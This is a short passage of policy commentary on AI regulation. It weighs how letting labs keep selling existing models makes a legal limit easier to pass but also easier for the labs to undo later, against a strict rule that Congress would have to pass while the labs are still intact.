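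The terms that make a limit easier to pass can also make it easier to undo. If labs may go on selling their existing models, they have less reason to fight the law, but they also keep the revenue and lobbyists to attack it later. A strict rule would probably break up the labs within a few years and scatter their staff among companies that make narrow tools. But Congress would have to pass that rule while the labs were still intact and had their whole business to lose.
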